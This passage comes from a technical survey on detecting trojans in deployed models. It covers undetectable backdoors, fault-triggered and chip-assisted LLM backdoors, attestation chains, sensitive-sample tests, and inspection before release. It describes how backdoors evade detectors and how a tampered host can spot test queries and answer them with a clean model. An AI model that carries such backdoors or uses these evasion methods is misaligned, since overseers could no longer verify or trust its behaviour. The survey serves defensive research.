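The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Cosines of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6 become −0.8, 0.3 and −0.6, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

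Each gᵢ still looks like an ordinary random vector. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, even given all the weights and the training data, can distinguish the trojaned classifier from a clean one unless it can also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The attacker trains the classifier honestly and tampers only with the random numbers, so a buyer who supplied those numbers and got proof that the training used them could prevent the attack. The trojan is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives k.

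Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this trojan in September 2026 with ordinary scientific software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Their classifier took 64 numbers as input and was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the secret vector changed 86.9% of the trojaned classifier's answers at first, and 99.9% after they corrected a poor choice of settings. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, found no sign of the trojan.

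This result has two weaknesses. First, adding a random vector of the same kind changed about half the classifier's answers, so the classifier was fragile even without the secret. Second, the proof covers large problems, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that theirs was large enough to be hard. They did not test lattice-reduction algorithms, the standard tool for such problems, which might well find the vector at this size.

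Random Fourier features are also far simpler than the network in a camera. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with a random matrix A. The attacker generates A together with a secret vector z, whose entries are all 1 or −1, such that Az is almost zero. The first layer then produces almost the same output for x and x + z, so the attacker can alter an input without changing the answer. A is so close to truly random that no test could reliably identify it as tampered with, even with unlimited computing power.

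Srivastava also has a theorem in favour of white-box access. It assumes a probe that reads the model's internal values and recognises triggered inputs better than chance. With a good probe, estimating the harm to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples. But these samples come from real use and include triggered inputs, and the query-only testers in the other theorems never get such samples. A tester who had them and could recognise wrong answers could measure the harm to the same precision with about 740 queries and no white-box access.

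### Triggers outside the input

An inspector with unlimited time could in principle find the triggers described so far by trying every input, but this would not reveal a trigger that is a physical fault. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, from July 2026, the attacker trains an 8-bit network to give a chosen answer whenever a particular intermediate value is 127. Ordinary pictures do not trigger the trojan. The attacker produces the value by firing an electromagnetic pulse at the chip, or briefly disturbing its power supply, at the right moment.

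On a common type of microcontroller, 6% to 34% of pulses changed the intended byte. Every successful fault made the model give the attacker's answer. An attacker can keep trying, and in one version, where 13% of pulses worked, the first success took a median of six attempts. Without a fault, the trojaned models were about as accurate as clean ones.

The researchers tried four detectors (Neural Cleanse, STRIP, activation clustering and ABS) on trojans at three depths in the network. The table shows how many of the four found each trojan.

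| Value that the fault changes | Handwritten digits | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel of the input | 4 | 3 |
| An output of the first layer | 3 | 1 |
| An output of the second layer | 1 | 0 |

An inspector can reproduce a changed pixel in a picture, but a changed value deeper in the network may have no equivalent in the input. When the researchers injected the fault during STRIP's tests, STRIP detected the trojan almost perfectly, but it also rejected nearly every clean picture because the fault triggers the trojan on all of them.

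An inspector with the weights could instead overwrite intermediate values in software, one at a time, and see whether the network then gives every input the same class. This should be practical for a small network, but it is impossible with queries alone. A device can also guard against single faults by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. This check stopped all 500 pulses aimed at the step that copies the input, although two well-timed faults could still get past it.

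### A trojan split between model and chip

A supplier who adapts an owner's model to a custom accelerator may be able to change both the weights and the circuits. HAMLOCK, an earlier attack, did this to image classifiers. In the camera, a yellow square would produce an unusually large value inside the network, and a small circuit would detect that value and raise the score for "speed limit 80". The model would classify the sign correctly if the same weights ran on any other hardware.

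In November 2026, Amgain, Paria and colleagues extended the attack to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*. They edit the weights so that a trigger word puts a few intermediate values in an unusual order, such as the 12th larger than the 80th. Comparators on the chip detect that order, and the chip then overwrites a few values in a later layer with a pattern that no prompt could produce. Other edited weights turn this pattern into the attacker's chosen response.

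Two models refused at least 99.6% of harmless requests that contained the trigger when they ran on the altered chip, and fewer than 10% without it. The trigger can also be a word that the model writes, which screening the prompts does not catch. The extra circuits raised estimated power use by 0.07%, but that estimate comes from a chip design for a tiny language model, while the attack results come from models with up to 7 billion weights.

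Amgain and colleagues report detection as AUC, which the previous section called AUROC. They compare prompts with and without the trigger instead of whole models. Suppose two triggered prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The triggered prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value below that means the detector tends to score clean prompts higher than triggered ones.

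The trojan was dormant without the altered chip. In that state, two detectors that use the model's outputs had AUCs of 0.46 to 0.53, and two that also use its weights and internal values did about as badly, at 0.39 to 0.55. They had little to detect because the model refused or complied much as a clean one would.

With the altered chip active, the AUCs of the two output-based detectors ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. One detector had an AUC of 0.82 but detected only 2.1% of triggered prompts because its alarm threshold was too strict. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a third method, BEAT, detected 93% to 97% of triggered jailbreaks when the harmful text began with the first word. When the attacker delayed that text by 32 tokens, BEAT detected at most 12%.

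Checking the weights on a trusted computer is not enough if the chip's supplier is a suspect. The inspector also has to query the finished device, which can reveal the trojan if a query contains the trigger.

### Extracting the model in order to inspect it

Extracting the model and examining the copy with white-box methods does little to avoid these limits, because the surrogate is unreliable on pictures unlike those in the queries. If a trigger appears in one picture in a million, 130,000 queries have about a 12% chance of including it even once, and one example would hardly be enough to train the trojan into the surrogate. An inspector who had many triggered pictures would already have found the trojan and would not need the surrogate to detect it.

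A surrogate might occasionally pick up a trojan from traces in the original model's answers to pictures without the trigger. The watermarks that THEMIS planted, which are technically trojans, mostly survived in surrogates. But a clean surrogate is weak evidence that the original is clean.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) defines an exact copy as one that matches the original on every input, so an exact copy would include the trojan. In practice, researchers accept slightly less, and the definition in *Navigating the Deep* allows the copy to be wrong with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, a copy could meet the definition and still lack a trojan that fires once in a million inputs. The hard-label attack by Ito and colleagues missed neurons that were active at most 1% of the time, and a trojan might well use neurons like these.

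Confirming that a copy is complete is also difficult. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. No known method solves every case efficiently, though some cases may be easy.

Better query-based extraction methods would not help an inspector tell whether a model contains the signature trojan. The clean and trojaned models give the same answer to every query that an inspector can feasibly construct, so any efficient extraction method would produce the same copy from both.

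Unlike queries, power and radio measurements can reveal calculations that do not affect the answer, such as a failed signature check. An inspector using them would face the same obstacles as a thief trying to copy the model, and a copy of the weights would still leave out any part of the trojan built into the chip.

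## Checking a sealed model: attestation, test inputs and inspection before release

An inspector with a sealed camera needs to know whether it is running the model that the owner released, and whether that model contains a trojan. Cryptography and protected hardware can show fairly reliably that the camera runs the released model, but not that the model is clean, because a trojan in the official release has the correct signature and hash. Someone therefore has to examine the model before the owner seals it, and the camera has to prove that it runs the examined version.

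### From a signed release to a running camera

The chain starts with a manifest, a signed list of what the camera should run. Oesch and colleagues want it to cover the model, the code that prepares the pictures, the runtime, the accelerator's settings and the allowed versions. The owner writes a hash of each file into the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The camera holds the matching public key and rejects any release with a wrong signature or hash.

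An attacker could still install an old release that the owner signed before discovering a flaw in it. To prevent this, the camera stores a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up, and rejects any release with a lower version number.

A hostile operating system could skip all these checks, so the camera must also verify its own start-up. In the layered scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe in RFC 9334, each program measures the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, which hashes the core of the operating system before loading it. That core can then hash the app and its model. A program must not be able to alter its own measurement, so the previous program signs the measurement or stores it where the measured program can't change it.

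The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number, to a protected component in the camera. The component signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements with a key held in the camera, so an attacker cannot replay an earlier report. If the measurements match the manifest, the owner's server can release the key that decrypts the model.

Anyone who extracts the camera's signing key can forge these reports, as TEE.fail demonstrated on servers. An attacker might also copy the key in the factory. According to Birkholz and colleagues, protection on devices ranges from specialised chips that resist physical attack to just a sturdy case for something simple like a Bluetooth speaker.

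### What the report has to cover

A hash of the model file leaves most of the camera unchecked.

| Part of the camera | What the signed report should include | Tampering that a hash of the model would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code before and after the network | Hash of the app and its settings | A false rotation value, or code that replaces "stop" |
| Runtime and drivers | Hash of each program | A runtime that loads a different model after the check |
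| Accelerator | Its own measurement of firmware and settings | Settings that change its results |

Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the main processor does not verify the state of an attached accelerator. RFC 9334 treats such a machine as a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead part sends all of it to the verifier. This evidence still would not reveal an altered circuit like HAMLOCK's, because the chip could report the correct firmware.

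### Linking an answer to the model

Suppose the camera hashes its model at 8:00, a hostile program overwrites some weights at 8:05, and the camera misreads a stop sign at 9:00. A report signed at 9:01 may still contain the correct hash from 8:00. The nonce proves only that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measurements may be much older.

A stronger approach is to sign each answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a language model's weights once at start-up and reuses the hash for later runs. For each answer, the protected hardware signs a statement linking the model, inputs and standing instructions to the output. Reusing the hash is safe only if nobody can change the weights in protected memory.

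Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a system of this kind for microcontrollers (*VECODI*, 2026). Their 76 KB image classifier did not fit in the board's 64 KB of secure memory, so the secure side temporarily locks a region of ordinary memory against all other software. Code in that region reads the sensor, runs the network and returns the answer. The secure side then signs the answer together with the identities of the code and the model and a counter that prevents replay. The verifier doesn't need to see the picture, which protects the user's privacy.

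One run took 1,162 milliseconds, of which the protection added 0.83. Producing the signature took another 230 milliseconds, far longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames on the sign-reading camera. A faster chip would shorten the signing time, and the camera could sign each second's answers together.

Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including the injected faults described earlier. They also assume that the owner is honest, which an inspector cannot do. Their system lets the owner cap the number of runs to hinder extraction, but this cap would also stop an inspector from making millions of queries.

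### Attesting to language models

A language model is usually too large for a device to hash in full repeatedly while the model runs. *AttestLLM* (2025) checks a few layers at a time instead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues train a watermark averaging 20 bits into each layer. After every 100 tokens of output, the TEE copies some randomly chosen layers, runs them on secret stored inputs and checks their watermarks. If a watermark is wrong, the TEE blocks the model and resets the device.

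On an Arm processor, this added 8% to 9% to the time per token and about 7% to energy use. Running the whole model in the TEE added 473% to 626% to the time.

If an attacker has altered t of a model's 36 layers and each check samples four, the chance of escaping r checks is

[C(36 − t, 4) / C(36, 4)]ʳ.

With four altered layers and ten checks, this is 0.7%. With one altered layer it is 31%, and a trojan may need only one. The formula also assumes that any alteration damages the watermark. The researchers tested this by retraining whole layers, but a single flipped bit might leave all 20 watermark bits intact. Since the TEE already copies the sampled layers, it could also hash them to detect any change.

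The design assumes that the operating system is trustworthy and correctly reports which parts of memory hold the model. An attacker who controls the operating system could point the TEE to a clean copy of the model while running a different one.

### Proofs that do not rely on the device's hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a verifier confirm that a particular model produced a particular output without trusting the machine or seeing the weights. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, binds the owner to one set of weights. The machine running the model then produces a proof that anyone can check against the commitment.

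In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a language model with 32 billion weights. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one server graphics card, and the proof was 134.8 MiB. Checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Across three models, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Solberg reports that Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB. However, FlashProve needs about 260 GB of memory, and by default each proof checks only one token.

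Memory also limits the gains from faster hardware. *zkComposer* (2026) found that an earlier system got no faster beyond 16 threads on a 192-core machine, because the threads were waiting for data.

At Sable's ratio, a camera that can only just handle 30 frames a second would need at least 41 seconds to prove one second of driving. A more realistic use is to settle disputes. The camera could save a picture and its output, and the owner could later prove on a server what the committed model outputs for that picture. If the outputs differ, something in the camera had changed. If they match, the committed model may still contain a trojan.

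### Test pictures that react to small changes

Many devices do not support attestation, but their owners can still test them with queries. Ordinary quality tests are poor at detecting a changed model. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), language-model deployments with six kinds of tampering passed one standard test 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the untampered deployment.

A better test uses pictures on which the model is almost undecided. Suppose a small change to the weights lowers the "stop" score by 0.3 points. The model still answers "stop" for a clear stop sign, where that score led by 8 points, but its answer changes for a picture where the lead was only 0.1.

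He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, call such pictures sensitive samples. They start with an ordinary picture x and adjust it to increase

‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²,

the sum of the squared slopes of the model's outputs f with respect to its weights W, while keeping the picture natural-looking. The owner records the original model's answers and later compares them with the deployed model's. The table shows how often at least one answer changed when the model returned only its top label.

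| Change to the model | 1 picture | 2 pictures | 3 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan added to a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Road-sign model made to read "stop" as "speed limit 100" | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Road-sign model made to misread "stop" as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Image classifier converted from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% |

For the model that misread "stop" as any other sign, two ordinary pictures detected the change only 10.6% of the time.

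The last row matters because models on devices are normally converted to 8 bits. Test pictures made for the 32-bit model would raise alarms on untampered cameras, so the owner has to make them for the converted model. He and colleagues report no false alarms, since their models always gave the same answer to the same picture. Answers may not be identical across cameras with different accelerators, which can round numbers differently.

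Later methods need similarly few queries. *PublicCheck* (2022), which generates test pictures that anyone can use, needs about five. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models, whose answers vary from run to run. It looks for prompts on which the original model is confident of its next token but small weight changes would disturb that confidence. It then uses a statistical test to distinguish tampering from ordinary randomness. With five prompts, it detected light retraining with up to 98.8% accuracy.

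These tests do not cover changes outside the model. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* concludes that a hidden instruction added to a language model's prompt evades such tests by design, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### How a compromised device could recognise the test

A tampered device could keep a copy of the original model, use it to answer the test images and use the altered model for everything else. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dishonest cloud host could do this. They trained detectors on the model's scores and intermediate results for each image. When the host knew which method the owner used, the detectors caught 96% to 100% of the test images and wrongly flagged at most 4.8% of ordinary ones.

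The table shows the effect across 270 altered models. Each query count is the average number of queries needed to see ten changed answers. The counts in the third column follow from the rates in the second.

| Test pictures | Answers that change | Queries, host does not cheat | Queries, host filters tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 77 | 96,400 |
| IBSF (several classes nearly tie) | 45.8% | 22 | 61,400 |
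| SDBF (steep boundaries between classes) | 49.4% | 20 | At least 450,000 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 34 | 2,602 |
| MiSentry (designed to look ordinary) | 20.8% | 48 | 1,651 |
| Ordinary pictures | 7.1% | 141 | 143 |

Once the host filters inputs, ordinary pictures work better as tests than any of the special ones. But the 7.1% is an average that includes crude changes such as pruning, and a careful trojan would change far fewer of the model's answers to ordinary pictures.

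If tampering changes the answers to test pictures more often than to ordinary ones, by a margin Δ, the host can always tell the two apart with a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2. For IBSF, Δ is 0.387, so the minimum is 69%. The detectors did much better, mostly because the methods leave other traces in the pictures. Hoque and colleagues tried to remove those traces with a new method, which cut the detection rate to 60%, but its successfully modified pictures were hardly more sensitive than ordinary ones.

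The owner can benefit from keeping the method secret. When the host's detector was trained only on MiSentry, it caught just 25% of PublicCheck's pictures, and it took 44 queries to get ten changed answers.

This trick would be harder on a small device than on a cloud host, because the device has to store two models and may have to run both on the same picture. It could still work on a camera with spare memory and computing time.

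### Inspecting the model before sealing it

None of these checks helps if the approved model has a trojan. Oesch and colleagues regard behavioural testing as the main remaining defence in that case, and the limits of queries make it a weak one. An alternative is to let an independent inspector read the weights before the owner seals them. It would work as follows:

1. The owner gives the inspector the exact file that the cameras will run, along with the surrounding code and the manifest.
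2. The inspector searches the model with white-box methods, looks for unexplained branches in its graph, and overwrites intermediate values to look for triggers outside the input.
3. The inspector signs a statement containing the file's hash, the version and the tests performed.
4. Each camera attests to the hash of the model it has loaded. A verifier accepts the camera only if that hash appears in both the owner's manifest and the inspector's statement.

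The inspector could work at the owner's premises under a confidentiality agreement, or the two parties could use a server TEE. With a TEE, they agree on an inspection program, and the owner uses attestation to check that the TEE is running it. The owner then sends the TEE the key to decrypt the model. Only a short result leaves the TEE, because detailed outputs, such as gradients, could reveal the weights. The owner would see the program in advance and could design a trojan to evade it, so the inspector should choose some of the tests at random inside the TEE.

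The arrangement works only if the inspector examines the file that ships. If the owner shows the inspector a clean model and ships another, the check at step 4 will fail because the hashes differ. To catch a quantisation trojan, the inspector has to examine the converted 8-bit file and repeat the conversion with clean software.

Some devices translate the model again for their accelerator after installation, so the inspector must also approve the translator or inspect its output for each type of chip. The device should hash the decrypted model, because encrypting the same model with a different key for each camera gives a different hash for each one.

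Per-device variants cause a similar difficulty, because each camera's model has its own hash. Oesch and colleagues suggest approving the source model together with the code that transforms it. The device would then have to attest that it applied the approved transformation to the approved model.

Inspection can also miss a trojan. The white-box undetectable trojans described earlier would pass, and so could an ordinary one that the inspector's tests aren't designed to catch. The signed statement should therefore list the tests performed rather than declare the model safe. Any update to the model needs another inspection, which may delay an urgent repair.

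### How much access an inspector needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. Information about how the developer trained and deployed the model also helps auditors choose what to test.

An inspector with a copy of the model could test it much faster than by querying the device. Checking 50 kinds of road sign for triggers that affect only one kind would take DeBackdoor 2,450 searches, or about 10 months on one camera. On a server's graphics card, the same searches would take about 41 hours, at roughly a minute each. The inspector could also run tests that are impossible through queries alone, such as scanning the model's last layer.

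The main argument against deeper access is that each person who can read the weights might leak them. Casper and colleagues respond that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce this risk. A TEE is one such safeguard, though server TEEs also have weaknesses. An owner could also keep the weights and offer fast queries with full scores, which would provide most of the speed gain. This would make extraction easier too, but the owner could limit the access to one known inspector.

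Another objection is that access to the weights may add little. AEVA, which uses only the model's output labels, was nearly as accurate as Neural Cleanse, which uses the weights, and DeBackdoor often did better. But those results depend on the search covering the type of trigger used, and an inspector cannot know beforehand whether it does. Reading the weights is most valuable for trojans that no feasible query would trigger, such as an undisguised signature check.

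The evidence favours giving the inspector both the weights and a finished camera, since the chip may hold part of a trojan.

### When a check fails

If one camera fails, the owner can revoke its credentials to cut it off from future updates and keys. Oesch and colleagues advise giving every device its own credentials and not letting any device sign releases for the others.

If an inspector later finds a trojan in an approved model, the owner has to withdraw approval of its hash, which affects every camera running that model. Rollback protection will reject the previous version, so to return to it the owner has to sign it again under a new version number.

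Malicious software on a compromised camera may also block the repair. RFC 9334 describes a watchdog timer in protected hardware that restarts the device unless the timer regularly receives fresh proof of the device's health. This defeats such software, but it could also restart a healthy device that has lost its connection.

False alarms also do harm. When few cameras are compromised, most alarms may come from healthy ones, as with the trojan scanners. Oesch and colleagues warn that grounding a working drone or stopping a patient's heart monitor could do as much damage as an attack. An attacker might also set off a tamper alarm to shut down a device at a critical moment.

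When a check fails, AttestLLM blocks the model and resets the device. This may be acceptable for a chat assistant but could be dangerous in a moving car. If a car's camera fails a check, the car could keep displaying the signs it detects, along with a warning, but stop using them to control its speed. A heart monitor could keep recording and sounding alarms while warning the doctor that its readings are unverified.

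Offline devices need such rules in advance, because no one can notify them when their model loses its approval. The owner could make each approval expire after a fixed period. With a 30-day limit, a camera that never connects would use a trojaned model for at most 30 days after its last approval, but a camera with a clean model in a remote area would also lose its approval after 30 days without a signal. A shorter limit reduces the time a device can run a trojaned model but causes more devices with clean models to lose functions, so a suitable limit for a doorbell may be far too short for a pacemaker.
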